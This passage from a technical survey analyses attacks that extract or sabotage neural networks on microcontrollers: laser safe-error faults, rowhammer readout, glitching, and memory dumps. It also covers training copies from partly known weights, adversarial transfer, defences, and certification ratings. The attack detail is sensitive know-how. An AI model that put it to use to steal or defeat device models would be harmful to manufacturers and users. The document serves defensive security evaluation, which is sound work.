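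Testing only the sign bits saves the most time, but the adversary can then no longer use the rule that fills in the higher bits. Negative weights never produce a visible change, so the adversary has to treat every sign bit without an effect as 1, as Dumont and colleagues did. That worked well in their simulation of the MLP. For the CNN, the recovery rates of 80% and 90% come from tests on all the bits, so an adversary who spends 15 or 154 days on the sign bits can't count on reaching those rates. Hector and colleagues also suggest testing only the four leading bits, which takes half as long as testing all the bits and keeps part of the rule.

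### When the device returns only a label

The attack compares complete sets of scores, and a difference of one step in any score is enough to reveal a change. An adversary who sees only the label can detect a change only if the fault alters the winning class.

The two-class example shows how much this reduces sensitivity. If the first class leads by 0.5, a fault that reduces the lead by about 0.03 typically changes the score by one step. Changing the label would require reducing the lead by more than 0.5, about 15 times as much. Most of the small changes that reveal lower bits would become invisible. The rule for higher bits would also become less effective, because it needs a visible change further to the right.

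The adversary could compensate by choosing inputs very close to the boundary between two classes. The binary search described earlier finds such inputs from labels alone. Hector and colleagues similarly suggest crafting Uncertain inputs with adversarial-example methods that use only the model's decisions. Their genetic search would not work here because it ranks pictures by their scores.

An input near a decision boundary exposes only some faults. If the network barely classifies a picture as a cat, a fault that favours "dog" changes the label but one that favours "cat" does not, so the adversary needs pictures on both sides of the boundary. In a network with ten classes, the last-layer weights for "truck" have no effect on the choice between cat and dog, so the adversary would need near-boundary pictures for every class, and perhaps many more inputs in total.

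The published attack compares scores, and Hector and colleagues did not test it with labels. CEA-Leti, however, says that attackers compare the model's "output decisions" with and without faults, which suggests that labels are enough.

### Random scaling and other defences

The attack relies on the network giving exactly the same scores every time it sees the same input. Hector and colleagues propose adding randomness to prevent this. In their test on the CNN, the chip drew eight random factors between 0.9 and 1 for each run and used each one to scale eight of the 64 channels in the last convolutional layer. Accuracy fell only from 79.40% to 79.30%. Two runs without a fault then usually give different scores, so the attacker can no longer infer from a difference that a fault changed anything.

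The adversary can respond by repeating each run and averaging the scores. Hector and colleagues measured how far two such averages differ when there is no fault, on the scale of 0 to 127:

| Runs averaged | Average difference per score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

They conclude that the adversary needs at least 1,000 runs, each with its own fault, for every input. This would extend the attack on the small MLP from 3.1 hours to 129 days, and the test of the CNN's sign bits from 233 days to more than 600 years.

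The estimate of 1,000 runs seems too high for faults with large effects. Suppose a fault lowers the winning score from 110 to 40 and the other classes gain the lost 70 points. The average change across ten scores is 14, which would probably be detectable after about ten runs. The adversary might therefore still recover many sign bits, but not the lower-order bits. Hector and colleagues did not test the attack with averaging against a protected network, so we don't know how many bits it would recover.

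A more traditional defence is to compute everything twice and withhold the result if the two computations differ. Against a safe-error attack, this can help the adversary. If a fault changes the weight in one of the computations, the chip reports an error, and the adversary learns that the bit was 0. A check on the stored weights would help the adversary even more, because it would also catch changes too small to affect the scores. The title of Yen and Joye's paper describes the problem with such checks: *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*. Correcting the error without reporting it avoids this problem, because the output is then the same whatever the bit was.

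A sensor that detects the laser itself doesn't reveal the bit either, because it responds to every shot. *SNIFF* cites a sensor that detected 97% of laser faults and 100% of electromagnetic ones, and added 1.1% to the chip area. A chip that permanently shut down after the first alarm would almost certainly stop an attack that needs tens of thousands of shots. But it might also shut down after a false alarm, which a doorbell manufacturer may not accept.

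### *SNIFF* and the last layer

*SNIFF* takes a more direct route to the weights of the last layer. Its adversary already knows the earlier layers and can therefore calculate the inputs to the last one. A fault then reverses the sign of one product of an input and a weight, and the adversary calculates the weight from the size of the change in the scores:

$$w=\frac{1}{2I}\,\ln\left(\frac{1/\tilde z-1}{1/z-1}\right)$$

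Here *I* is the known input to the weight, and *z* and *z̃* are the affected class's scores without and with the fault, on a scale of 0 to 1. Suppose *I* is 2, *z* is 0.6457 and *z̃* is 0.3543. The fraction is 3.32, its logarithm is 1.2, and dividing by 4 gives a weight of 0.3.

The attack in *SNIFF* needs one fault per weight, whereas the safe-error attack may need thousands. *SNIFF* tested a ResNet-50 whose last layer has 2,048 inputs and ten classes, so the adversary needs 20,480 faults for the weights and ten more for the biases. The recovered values were correct to at least 10⁻¹³, but the experiments simulated the faults in software, with 64-bit numbers and full-precision scores.

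The method doesn't transfer to an 8-bit chip as it stands. A floating-point number has a separate sign bit, so flipping it turns 0.3 into −0.3, and the attacker can work out the weight from the size of the change. In two's complement, flipping the sign bit always changes the value by 128, turning 125 into −3 and 5 into −123, so the attacker learns only the sign. The formula also fails when a coarse score rounds to 127 out of 127, because *z* is then 1 and the denominator is zero.

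### *BarkBeetle* and later work

*BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) is the most concrete later demonstration of extraction by faults on a microcontroller, but it attacks decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree classifies an input by a series of comparisons, such as "is the temperature below 20?". Each answer leads to another comparison or to a final label.

The faults force a comparison to go a particular way. Suppose three successive comparisons test whether the same number is below 3, below 6 and below 9. An adversary can find the threshold of 3 by changing the number and watching the label. But any number below 3 also passes the other two tests, so their thresholds stay hidden along this path. If a fault makes the chip behave as if the number were below 3, the adversary can raise the number until the second comparison fails, which reveals the threshold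 of 6. Forcing the second comparison as well reveals the threshold of 9.

In software, the attack recovered a tree with 147 leaves in 4,092 queries, 831 of them with faults, while an earlier attack that used only queries needed 11,460. For the smallest tree, which had nine leaves, the new attack needed 164 queries and the earlier one 169. Wang and colleagues then used voltage glitches on an RP2350 running a tree for diagnosing diabetes. They produced all 29 faults needed to attack this tree. The glitches often missed, so this took 703 extra runs according to their results section, though their introduction gives about 1,900.

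In their demonstration, Wang and colleagues made the attack easier by switching off the chip's glitch detection and timing the glitches from a trigger signal. They also assumed that a side channel would reveal when each comparison takes place. It is also unclear how an adversary who doesn't know the tree would always recognize a successful glitch.

Even so, the attack avoids two of the safe-error attack's difficulties. It doesn't need a fault that depends on a stored bit, so cheap equipment is enough. It can also work from labels alone if the adversary can tell the leaves apart, because taking the wrong branch in a tree often leads to a different label. But the attack relies on comparisons between an input and a secret threshold, which a neural network doesn't offer because each weight contributes a small amount to a large sum. The result is therefore a warning for products that use decision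 trees, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to extract a network's weights.

Work on neural networks has continued on a smaller scale. In *Exploring fault injection attacks against embedded neural networks*, a master's thesis that Dumont helped supervise, Ren (2024) simulated faults in small MLPs to study reverse engineering. Hommes and colleagues cite fault attacks on a microcontroller's neural network that use waveform pattern matching, which may help an adversary time faults without a trigger signal. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laser test of the safe-error attack on a network as large as the CNN, or on one whose weights the researchers did not already know.

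## From partly known weights to a working copy

After the safe-error attack, the adversary knows only some of the weight bits. Hector and colleagues found that filling in the unknown bits at random gives a CNN copy with only 26% accuracy, even when at least 90% of the most significant bits are known.

A rough calculation shows why the copy is so poor. Each filter in the CNN's second and third layers has 800 weights. If the gaps are spread evenly, about 80 of these weights have no known bits, and the copy has random numbers between −128 and 127 in their place, with a typical size of 74. Most trained weights are much smaller. If their typical size is 20, the 80 random weights disturb the filter's sum by about as much as all 800 real weights contribute to it.

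Random bits are also a poor guess for the unknown ones, because after 5,000 inputs the safe-error attack has probably found nearly all of the CNN's bits that are 0. An adversary who filled every gap with a 1 would usually be right. Hector and colleagues don't report trying this.

Instead, they train the copy and use the known bits to limit the values its weights can take. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) had developed this method in *DeepSteal* for networks on ordinary computers.

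### The range of a partly known weight

Each known leading bit halves the range in which a weight can lie.

| Known leading bits | Possible weights | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 127 | 63.5 |
| 00 | 0 to 63 | 31.5 |
| 110 | −64 to −33 | −48.5 |
| 0111110 | 124 to 125 | 124.5 |

A lower bit is of little use without the bits to its left. If the adversary knows only that the last bit is 1, the weight could be any odd number from −127 to 127. Rakin and colleagues recover bits in scattered positions, so they ignore any lower bit unless they have also recovered every bit to its left, including the sign bit.

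The safe-error attack avoids this problem because its rule for higher bits fills in every bit to the left of a proven 0. The known bits therefore always form an unbroken run from the sign bit to a 0, so the attack can find all eight bits only if the weight is even. For 125, it can get only as far as the last row of the table.

### Training within the ranges

The method treats the copy's weights differently depending on how much the adversary knows:

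- If all eight bits are known, the weight gets its exact value and training never changes it. Specialists call this *freezing*.
- If only some leading bits are known, the weight starts in the middle of its range, and training can move it within that range.
- If no bits are known, the weight starts at a random value and training can move it freely.

Training then minimizes this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sub}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}\left(M'(x),y\right)+\lambda\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|\Theta_l-\Theta_l^{mean}\right\|,\qquad \Theta_l^{mean}=\frac{\Theta_l^{min}+\Theta_l^{max}}{2}$$

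The first term is the usual training error, which compares the copy's scores *M′(x)* for a picture *x* with the true label *y*. The second is a penalty summed over the network's *L* layers. *Θ_l* holds the copy's weights in layer *l*, and *Θ_l^mean* holds the midpoints of their ranges. *λ* sets the penalty's strength and is zero for weights without known bits.

Suppose the first two bits of a weight are 0, so it must lie between 0 and 63, and it is currently 50. Over one pass through the data, the training error might push it up to 70, while the penalty pulls it gently towards 31.5. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the weight stays in range, so if it ends the pass above 63, the program *clips* it, setting it back to 63.

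The middle of the range is a questionable target. When only the sign of a positive weight is known, the penalty pulls the weight towards 63.5, although most weights in a trained network are closer to zero. Rakin and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that *λ* is so small, for example 0.0001, that the training error largely determines the weight's final value. They also switch off the penalty and the clipping for the last few rounds of training.

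Their test without the penalty supports them. With the same recovered bits, a copy of ResNet-18 reached 86.3% accuracy with the penalty and 78.8% without it. The victim's *accuracy under attack* is its accuracy on adversarial examples made on the copy, so a lower figure means a more useful copy. It was 5.2% with the penalty and 31.3% without.

### *DeepSteal* on a desktop computer

Rakin and colleagues assume an adversary who runs an ordinary program on the victim's computer. Like the adversary in Hector and colleagues' work, this adversary knows the architecture and has about 8% of the training data, with labels, but never sees the network's outputs.

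The attack uses rowhammer to read the victim's weights without changing them. Some DRAM cells flip under hammering only if the cells directly above and below them hold the opposite value. The adversary's program arranges for a page of the victim's weights to be placed next to such a cell in its own memory, hammers, and checks whether the cell has flipped. This reveals the neighbouring weight bit with 95.7% accuracy on average.

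The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The attack recovered about 90% of the sign bits, and the copies made with recovered bits used only these.

| Victim (accuracy) | Bits used | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy under attack | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (93.2%) | None | 73.2% | 74.3% | 61.3% | – |
| ResNet-18 (93.2%) | Sign bits | 89.6% | 91.6% | 1.6% | 10.4 days |
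| ResNet-34 (93.1%) | None | 72.2% | 72.9% | 62.7% | – |
| ResNet-34 (93.1%) | Sign bits | 90.2% | 91.8% | 1.0% | 17.4 days |
| VGG-11 (90.0%) | None | 70.8% | 72.1% | 61.2% | – |
| VGG-11 (90.0%) | Sign bits | 81.6% | 83.3% | 18.6% | 8.9 days |

Extraction takes about 12 days on average. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so the attack recovered about 11 sign bits per second. The laser attack on the CNN would need about four minutes per bit, even in the 233-day version that tests only sign bits.

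Known bits can also replace some of the training data. The ResNet-18 copy trained with the recovered bits and about 1,000 labelled pictures reached 79.2% accuracy, more than the copy trained on four times as many pictures without the bits. This matters for a product like the faulty-pump detector, where labelled examples are scarce. Rakin and colleagues did not test the attack with no training data at all.

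The method also tolerates some wrong bits. In simulations with ResNet-18, errors in up to 5% of the recovered sign bits made almost no difference. The safe-error attack's rule for higher bits was wrong less than 1% of the time, so its errors are unlikely to be a problem.

### Results for the CNN and the MLP

Hector and colleagues trained copies of their two networks on 8% of the training data, using different shares of the most significant bits, along with any lower bits the attack had recovered.

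| Sign bits known (at least) | CNN: accuracy | CNN: fidelity | CNN: accuracy under attack | MLP: accuracy | MLP: fidelity | MLP: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.6% | 44.7% | 34.8% | 64.5% | 66.6% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 13.0% | 90.5% | 93.7% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 69.4% | 77.0% | 5.6% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 75.3% | 85.6% | 1.8% | 92.9% | 96.4% | 0.0% |
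| Victim itself | 79.4% | 100% | 0.4% | 94.9% | 100% | 0.0% |

Training raised the CNN copy's accuracy from 26% to 75.3%, about four percentage points below the victim's. Adversarial examples made on this copy lowered the victim's accuracy almost as much as examples made on the victim itself, which lowered it to 0.4%.

Recovering 90% of the CNN's sign bits instead of 80% takes ten times as many inputs. At 150 milliseconds per run, the attack would last 5.1 years instead of 186 days. Someone who only wants adversarial examples would probably stop at 80%, because at that point they already reduce the victim's accuracy to 5.6%.

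### The missing control

Hector and colleagues use the same amount of data, 8%, in every row of their table, so the CNN's rise from 40.6% to 75.3% shows that this training method works better with more recovered bits. They report no copy trained on the same data without any recovered bits, so we can't tell how much better their copy is than one trained on the pictures alone.

Knowing 60% of the bits may even make the copy worse. A simple network trained on a few thousand MNIST digits usually classifies about 90% correctly, but the MLP copy with 60% of the sign bits classified only 64.5% correctly. Rakin and colleagues saw a milder effect with VGG-11, where after a shorter attack the copy trained with all the usable bits produced slightly weaker adversarial examples than the copy trained without bits. They think the penalty is too strict when the adversary knows little. This hardly protects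 the victim, since an adversary can train both kinds of copy and keep the better one.

*DeepSteal* includes the control in the rows without bits. For ResNet-18, the sign bits added 16 points of accuracy and 17 points of fidelity. But the 73.2% accuracy without them is a weak baseline. The paper also lists two data-augmentation methods, which train on altered versions of the available pictures. With limited data and no stolen bits, they reached 87.4% and 87.7% on a larger network, where *DeepSteal* reached 91.9%. A thief who wants accuracy could therefore get close to that result with better training alone.

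On an easy task, knowing some of the weight bits improves the copy's accuracy even less. A copy of a traffic-sign classifier reached 98.7% accuracy without any known bits, compared with 99.1% for the victim. The bits still made the copy's adversarial examples more effective, reducing the victim's accuracy under attack from 68.3% to 43.5%.

Hector and colleagues' figures contain some evidence of copying even without a control. The best CNN copy agrees with the victim on 85.6% of pictures but is right on only 75.3%, so the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 10.3%. The victim is wrong on 20.6%, so the copy repeats at least half of the victim's mistakes. That seems a lot for a network that learned only from correct labels. Some of these pictures may confuse any small network, and a control would show how many.

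The MLP's accuracy under attack is weaker evidence. Hector and colleagues allowed each MNIST pixel to change by up to 30% of its full range, almost ten times the limit for CIFAR-10. With changes that large, adversarial examples made on an unrelated digit classifier might also have fooled the victim.

### Fault-assisted copies and query-only copies

Huckelberry and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier without injecting faults, by training on its hard labels. The fidelity of their copies is close to that of Hector and colleagues' best CNN copy, but the two experiments have little else in common.

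| | Queries only (Huckelberry and colleagues) | Faults (Hector and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | ResNet, 84.3% accuracy | Small CNN, 79.4% accuracy |
| Copy's architecture | Different from the victim's | Same as the victim's |
| Pictures | 50,000 unlabelled | 4,000 labelled |
| Output needed | Hard label | 8-bit scores |
| Fidelity | 82.7% to 83.8% | 85.6% |
| Copy's accuracy | 83.0% to 84.4% | 75.3% |
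| Victim's accuracy under attack (PGD) | 38.0% | 1.8% |
| Time with the device (calculated) | 0.5 to 3.4 hours | 5.1 years |

Both groups used the same limit on pixel changes, but the adversarial examples made on the fault-assisted copy were far more effective. This is probably because that copy has the victim's architecture and many similar weights, so a small change to a picture affects both networks in nearly the same way. A query-only copy can learn the same labels with quite different weights. Fidelity on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor predictor of how well adversarial examples will transfer.

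But the comparison probably overstates the advantage of faults. The victims differ, and one may be easier to fool. Huckelberry and colleagues also gave their adversary no knowledge of the architecture, and a query-only copy with the victim's exact layers might do better. In Rakin and colleagues' comparison, another black-box attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.5% using a substitute with a different architecture. Side channels can also produce close copies. Attacks using Coqueret and colleagues' side-channel copies fooled the victims more than 95% of the time, though on networks with high numerical precision.

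A fair test would be to run both attacks on the same 8-bit victim. The attacks could also be combined, because an adversary who can inject faults can also query the device. Hector and colleagues trained only on 4,000 true labels, although their adversary has unlimited queries. Adding the victim's answers for thousands of other pictures to the training data would take a few hours and might make up for many missing bits.

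A manufacturer can make adversarial examples less effective by including them in the training data, which is called *adversarial training*, but this doesn't prevent extraction. Rakin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained this way, and their copy agreed with it on 81.7% of pictures. Adversarial examples made on the copy reduced the victim's accuracy only from 83.6% to 76.8%, while examples made on the victim itself reduced it to 43.1%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on normal pictures, from 93.2% for the ordinary ResNet-18 to 83.6%.

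### Sabotage without a copy

An adversary who only wants a network to fail may not need its weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called CoarseHammer that needs only the network's architecture, not its weight values, training data or test images.

The attack targets the biases because many 8-bit networks store them as 32-bit integers. A flipped bit changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128, but can change a 32-bit bias by millions. If a neuron's sum is normally around 1,000 and a flip adds 1,048,576 to its bias, the neuron gives its maximum output for every picture. In a convolutional layer, the same bias applies at every position, so the whole channel is stuck at the maximum.

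Abumandour and colleagues simulated bit flips in six image and speech networks. Random flips in the biases and other 32-bit values reduced each network to chance accuracy (that of always giving the most common answer) in at least 89.8% of runs. This took at most 32 flips and often only a handful. When they spread 64 flips over all the stored bits, the typical accuracy of five of the six networks hardly changed.

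Three of the networks are small enough for a microcontroller. One of them, ResNet8, has 77,700 parameters, slightly fewer than Hector and colleagues' CNN. But Abumandour and colleagues ran their physical attack on a desktop computer and used rowhammer, which doesn't work on flash. They leave laser and other attacks on these values to future work. A microcontroller may also not store such values, since NNoM stores biases as 8-bit integers and Hector and colleagues' networks have none.

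Sabotage was already possible on a microcontroller without any knowledge of the weights. Gaine and colleagues reduced a clothing classifier to chance accuracy by making the processor skip one instruction. A copy is still useful to an adversary who wants to get past a particular camera, because both attacks require a fault in that camera. With a copy, the adversary can avoid touching it. They can buy a camera of the same model, copy its network at home and then show an adversarial pattern to the target camera. Sabotage may also fail to hide an intruder, since a person detector that outputs "person" for every image has chance accuracy on a balanced test but still reports everyone it sees.

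## Which real devices match which adversary

Each published attack makes assumptions about the adversary, some of which may not hold for a real product. The four products below are illustrations. Three use details from the firmware survey by Vasile and colleagues, whose 24 products include two video doorbells, an Accu-Chek insulin pump and a Samsung door lock. The survey doesn't show that any of these runs a neural network, so the networks here are hypothetical.

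| | Video doorbell | Vibration sensor | Heart monitor | Lock with face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely goal | Hiding a person | Competing product | Competing product | Admitting a stranger |
| Buying copies | Easy | Through a distributor or customer | May need a prescription | Easy |
| Replacing the sensor signal | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Yes, if the camera is separate |
| Output | Label | Label or condition score | Label | Open or closed |
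| Guessing the architecture | Likely | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Collecting data | Easy | Hard | Public recordings | Public pictures of faces |
| Opening the chip and keeping it for weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a secure chip resists |
| Cheapest route | Readout, then queries | Readout | Readout, then queries | The parts outside the secure chip |

### A video doorbell

The Smart-I doorbell switches on its camera when a visitor presses the button, and the owner can see the visitor in a phone app and open the door. Its open command line and unencrypted flash image, described earlier, make reading out the flash the easiest attack. If the image contained a network, an adversary could extract the network without querying it.

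On a locked single-chip doorbell, the next easiest route is to send images to the chip in place of the camera. The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues on a person detector fits this case better than any other published result. It needs only the predicted label, and the queries take between half an hour and 2.2 hours. The fit is imperfect because the attack uses the victim's training pictures, which a real adversary would not have.

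A burglar would probably gain little from copying the model. The best adversarial examples lowered the detector's accuracy by only 12.7 percentage points, even with control over every pixel, whereas a burglar would have to print the pattern on something. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a pattern on clothing could defeat a security camera, but they didn't test one. A burglar can also avoid detection by a doorbell like the Smart-I by not pressing the button, so a copy is useful only against a camera that is always on.

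### An industrial vibration sensor

The second illustration, the faulty-pump network from earlier sections, isn't based on a documented product. A competitor could buy the sensor or borrow one from a customer. Vibration sensors often send their measurements over the same kinds of wires that Huckelberry and colleagues include in their threat model, so the competitor should be able to replace the signal about as easily as a camera's.

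Data is the main obstacle to copying the sensor's model with queries or a laser, because recordings of broken pumps are hard to get. An adversary who can read the model from memory doesn't need these recordings.

Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024) report the closest published result, a model theft in the laboratory, in *Model theft attack against a tinyML application*. They attacked X-HEEP, an open-source microcontroller design, which they emulated on an FPGA. The emulated microcontroller ran a small digit classifier and accepted commands and pictures through a serial port, which an industrial sensor might also have for configuration.

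The program had a deliberately planted flaw. It copied as many bytes as the sender announced, even if they didn't fit in the space reserved for the picture. An oversized input could overwrite the address at which the program continues and make the chip run code contained in the input. Finding the right address took up to about 30 minutes. The injected code then sent the whole data memory out through the serial port.

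Finding the model in the dump was easy. A TensorFlow Lite file contains the characters "TFL3" four bytes after its start. It also stores the positions of its parts, so the adversary doesn't need to know where the file ends.

The attack requires no training data, but Porsia and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the hardware and its memory layout, as well as the planted flaw. The chip also lacked memory protection. With it, the manufacturer could let only the neural-network library read the model, so the code that handles commands could not. A similar attack on a commercial sensor would need a real flaw and might still fail.

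### A medical wearable

The third product is a heart monitor that labels each ten-second recording as normal or irregular. People have extracted firmware from a wearable medical device, the insulin pump in the firmware survey, so readout is again worth trying first.

Querying a heart monitor is slower than querying a camera. An adversary can feed an artificial heart signal into the electrodes. If the firmware waits for ten seconds of signal before each prediction, 50,000 queries take nearly six days, which is still practical for someone who owns the device.

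The device's answers are also more valuable here, because public heart recordings are available but an adversary may lack labels for the condition that the product detects. If a cardiologist needed 30 seconds for each recording, labelling 50,000 would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. The stolen device labels them unattended. Shafran and colleagues make an exception for such cases. None of the microcontroller experiments described so far copied a heart monitor, so the fidelity of such a copy is unknown.

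### A lock on a certified secure chip

The last product is a door lock that recognizes faces and contains a certified secure chip. A secure chip, or *secure element*, is a small computer hardened against physical attacks. CENELEC's draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) covers chips that should withstand attackers with considerable skill and resources.

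Where the network runs matters most. Secure chips mainly protect keys, and a manufacturer might well run face recognition on an ordinary microcontroller next to the secure chip. In that case, the secure chip's certificate is no evidence of how well the network is protected. The adversary can query the ordinary microcontroller through the camera's wires, or try to read its flash.

An adversary may have easier ways to attack a device than copying its neural network. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a guide for laboratories that evaluate chips in connected devices, lists attacks on the link between a secure chip and the rest of the system. The adversary can listen to the link, alter its messages or replace the secure chip.

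If the lock accepts five attempts a minute, 50,000 queries take about a week. But the attacks described earlier don't fit this lock well, because they copy networks with a fixed set of classes, while face recognition usually compares a picture with the faces of enrolled users. If the network did run inside the secure chip, readout and laser attacks would face defences that none of the extraction experiments on neural networks had to overcome.

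### Why one copy can serve against every unit

A manufacturer normally trains one network and writes the same weights to every unit. The adversary can therefore do the slow work of extraction at home, on a purchased unit, and use the result against all the others. Huckelberry and colleagues add that makers of such products often find firmware updates difficult or impossible, so an adversarial pattern that works once may keep working for years.

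A separate encryption key for each unit doesn't solve this. The key from one doorbell won't decrypt another's memory, but if both store the same weights, the adversary only needs to decrypt one.

Giving each unit different weights could help, depending on how they differ. The manufacturer could store the neurons in a different order in every unit, with almost no extra accuracy testing because the outputs stay the same. This would prevent a laser attacker from combining weight bits from several units, but a complete copy of one unit's network would still behave like all of them.

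To make a copy less useful, the networks have to make different mistakes, which requires training and testing many versions. Even then, adversarial examples might transfer, as they did to Huckelberry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier from a copy with a different architecture. A competitor who wants a good pump detector needs only one version.

### How laboratories rate an attack

Evaluation laboratories score the difficulty of an attack in points, called its *attack potential*. They rate elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples, and equipment. The system comes from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), and PSA Certified uses the same points for microcontrollers.

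It rates each factor twice, once for *identification* (finding the attack and making it succeed for the first time) and once for *exploitation* (repeating it on another unit using the first attacker's instructions). The laboratory adds the two totals.

The next table applies these points to Huckelberry and colleagues' query attack and to Hector and colleagues' laser attack. The ratings are estimates that no laboratory has confirmed. The laser ratings are for the version of the attack that recovers 80% of the CNN's sign bits in 186 days, carried out by an adversary who can solve the timing problem without help from the device.

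| Factor | Query: first device | Query: each repeat | Laser: first device | Laser: each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 3 | Up to a day: 3 | Over a month: 5 | Over a month: 8 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
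| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 13 | 14 |

The query attack is estimated to take a month on the first device because the adversary has to find the camera's wires and build something that imitates the camera. It counts as expert work because the Joint Interpretation Library uses that level for people who can put a newly published attack into practice. Someone with instructions could then repeat it in a day.

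If every unit had different weights, the totals would be 16 for the query attack and 27 for the laser attack. If all units share the same weights, the adversary doesn't have to repeat the attack on each one. The Joint Interpretation Library gives no points for exploitation once an attacker has exposed a master key that all units share. Its guide doesn't discuss neural networks, but the same reasoning seems to apply to shared weights. If it does, the totals fall to 9 for the query attack and 13 for the laser attack.

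A four-point difference seems small for two attacks that need such different resources. One reason is that PSA Certified's table gives five weeks and 186 days the same score. The Joint Interpretation Library has an extra step for attacks that take more than four months, which would raise the laser totals to 14 and 30. The version that recovers 90% of the sign bits takes 5.1 years and would probably count as "not practical", since the guide suggests a limit of three to five years for secrets that stay useful for a long time.

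Equipment ratings also leave room for judgement. The Joint Interpretation Library lists a high-end laser workstation as specialized, but its price guide puts equipment that costs over €200,000 in the next category, "bespoke". Plin's setup cost about $250,000. If that setup were rated as bespoke, the laser attack would score 15 with shared weights and 31 without, using the table above. The guide also lists an electrical glitching workstation as standard, while GlobalPlatform rates the equipment in its glitching examples as specialized.

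Three further rules or omissions affect the laser attack:

- An attack that reveals only part of a secret isn't complete. The laboratory has to consider how the attacker would get the rest. For a neural network, this means training on suitable data.
- Special samples can make an attack look easier than it is. The Joint Interpretation Library counts a trigger signal as help of this kind, and can add up to nine points for samples that attackers can't easily get. Hector and colleagues' laser test relied on such a signal.
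- Neither guide has an entry for training data. A laboratory could count the work of collecting it as elapsed time, but the points would hardly capture the difficulty of finding dozens of broken pumps.

The points therefore help compare attacks on one product, but they don't measure an attack's cost in money. An official rating under the EU's certification scheme for secure chips should use the current edition of the guide, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025).

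### What each protection takes away

A protection helps only if it removes something that the adversary needs. The table lists the main options.

| Protection | What it takes away | What remains possible | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only output | Reading and comparing scores | Training a copy on labels | None measured, probably small |
| Query limit | Tens of thousands of queries on one unit | Using several units | May block normal use |
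| Readout protection | Reading flash through the debug port | Bypassing the lock, queries, side channels | Usually built into the chip |
| Encrypted weights | Using a copied memory chip or update file | Queries, side channels, attacks on the key | Extra memory or time |
| Integrity check | Running altered firmware or weights | Reading and querying | Depends on the method |
| Fault sensor | Injecting faults unnoticed | Queries, passive measurement | 1.1% of chip area in one design |
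| Random scaling | Comparing single runs with and without a fault | Averaging many runs | 0.1 points of accuracy on the CNN |
| Different weights per unit | Reusing weights from another unit | Copying one unit | Not measured |

Query limits deserve more attention than they get. Suppose a doorbell camera starts only when somebody presses the button, and classifies at most 1,000 pictures a day. The 50,000 queries would then take 50 days instead of half an hour, and the 107 million runs needed for the laser attack in the rating would take about 294 years. The doorbell would have to keep its count when it loses power, and an adversary with 50 doorbells could still make the 50,000 queries in a day. A camera that runs continuously can't have such a limit, because at 30 pictures a second it would reach 1,000 in about 33 seconds.

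Encrypting the weights in flash would also hinder the safe-error attack, because a fault on the flash read could reveal only a bit of encrypted data, which is useless without the key. But the chip would need room in SRAM for the decrypted weights. Lai and colleagues' classifier needs 142 KB for weights and activations, more than the 128 KB of SRAM on the STM32L476RG. The chip would therefore have to decrypt the network in pieces for every picture, which takes time and energy.

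Integrity checks stop an adversary from installing altered firmware, but they do not keep weights secret. If a check reports a faulty read, a safe-error attacker can use that report to infer what the bit was. The Joint Interpretation Library lists ways to bypass fault sensors, such as disconnecting the sensor or finding a gap in what it monitors.

The stronger defences may be impractical for these products. In *Researchers Highlight Vulnerabilities and Security Concerns in Current Approaches to TinyML*, Halfacree reports on a survey which found that the most robust countermeasures against side channels and faults need too much chip area and computation. The article gives no measurements of either, so a manufacturer can't use it to judge whether a particular defence would fit. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the same survey considers the demands of readout protection, secure boot and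 adversarial training acceptable.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues also found a mismatch between attacks and defences in their review of 71 works on models that run on devices. Half of the defences address the theft of intellectual property, and none addresses adversarial attacks, which are the subject of about a third of the attack papers. A doorbell manufacturer will therefore find less help against printed patterns that fool its model than against competitors who copy it.

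### What certificates and laws require

PSA Certified levels set how difficult an attack a chip must resist. The chip has to withstand every relevant attack rated up to 15 points at Level 2, 20 at Level 3 and 24 at Level 4. GlobalPlatform expects most laser attacks to score 21 or more, so laboratories usually consider them only at Level 4. At Level 2, an attack that requires physical work on every target device is out of scope unless it reveals a secret that makes later attacks simple.

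The Level 2 certificate doesn't cover shared weights, although they look like such a secret and treating them as one would put both attacks rated above within Level 2's range. The certificate covers the *root of trust*, the part of the chip and its firmware that starts the device securely, stores keys and controls debugging. The manufacturer's application, which normally includes the network, is out of scope. The laboratories even assume that an attacker can find a flaw in the application's side of the chip and run code there.

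A certificate is still useful evidence about the debug lock, because laboratories test the lock. It can't show that a model stored in ordinary application memory is safe from malicious code, which was the situation in Porsia and colleagues' experiment. It also doesn't cover extraction through queries, because a chip that answers queries is working as intended.

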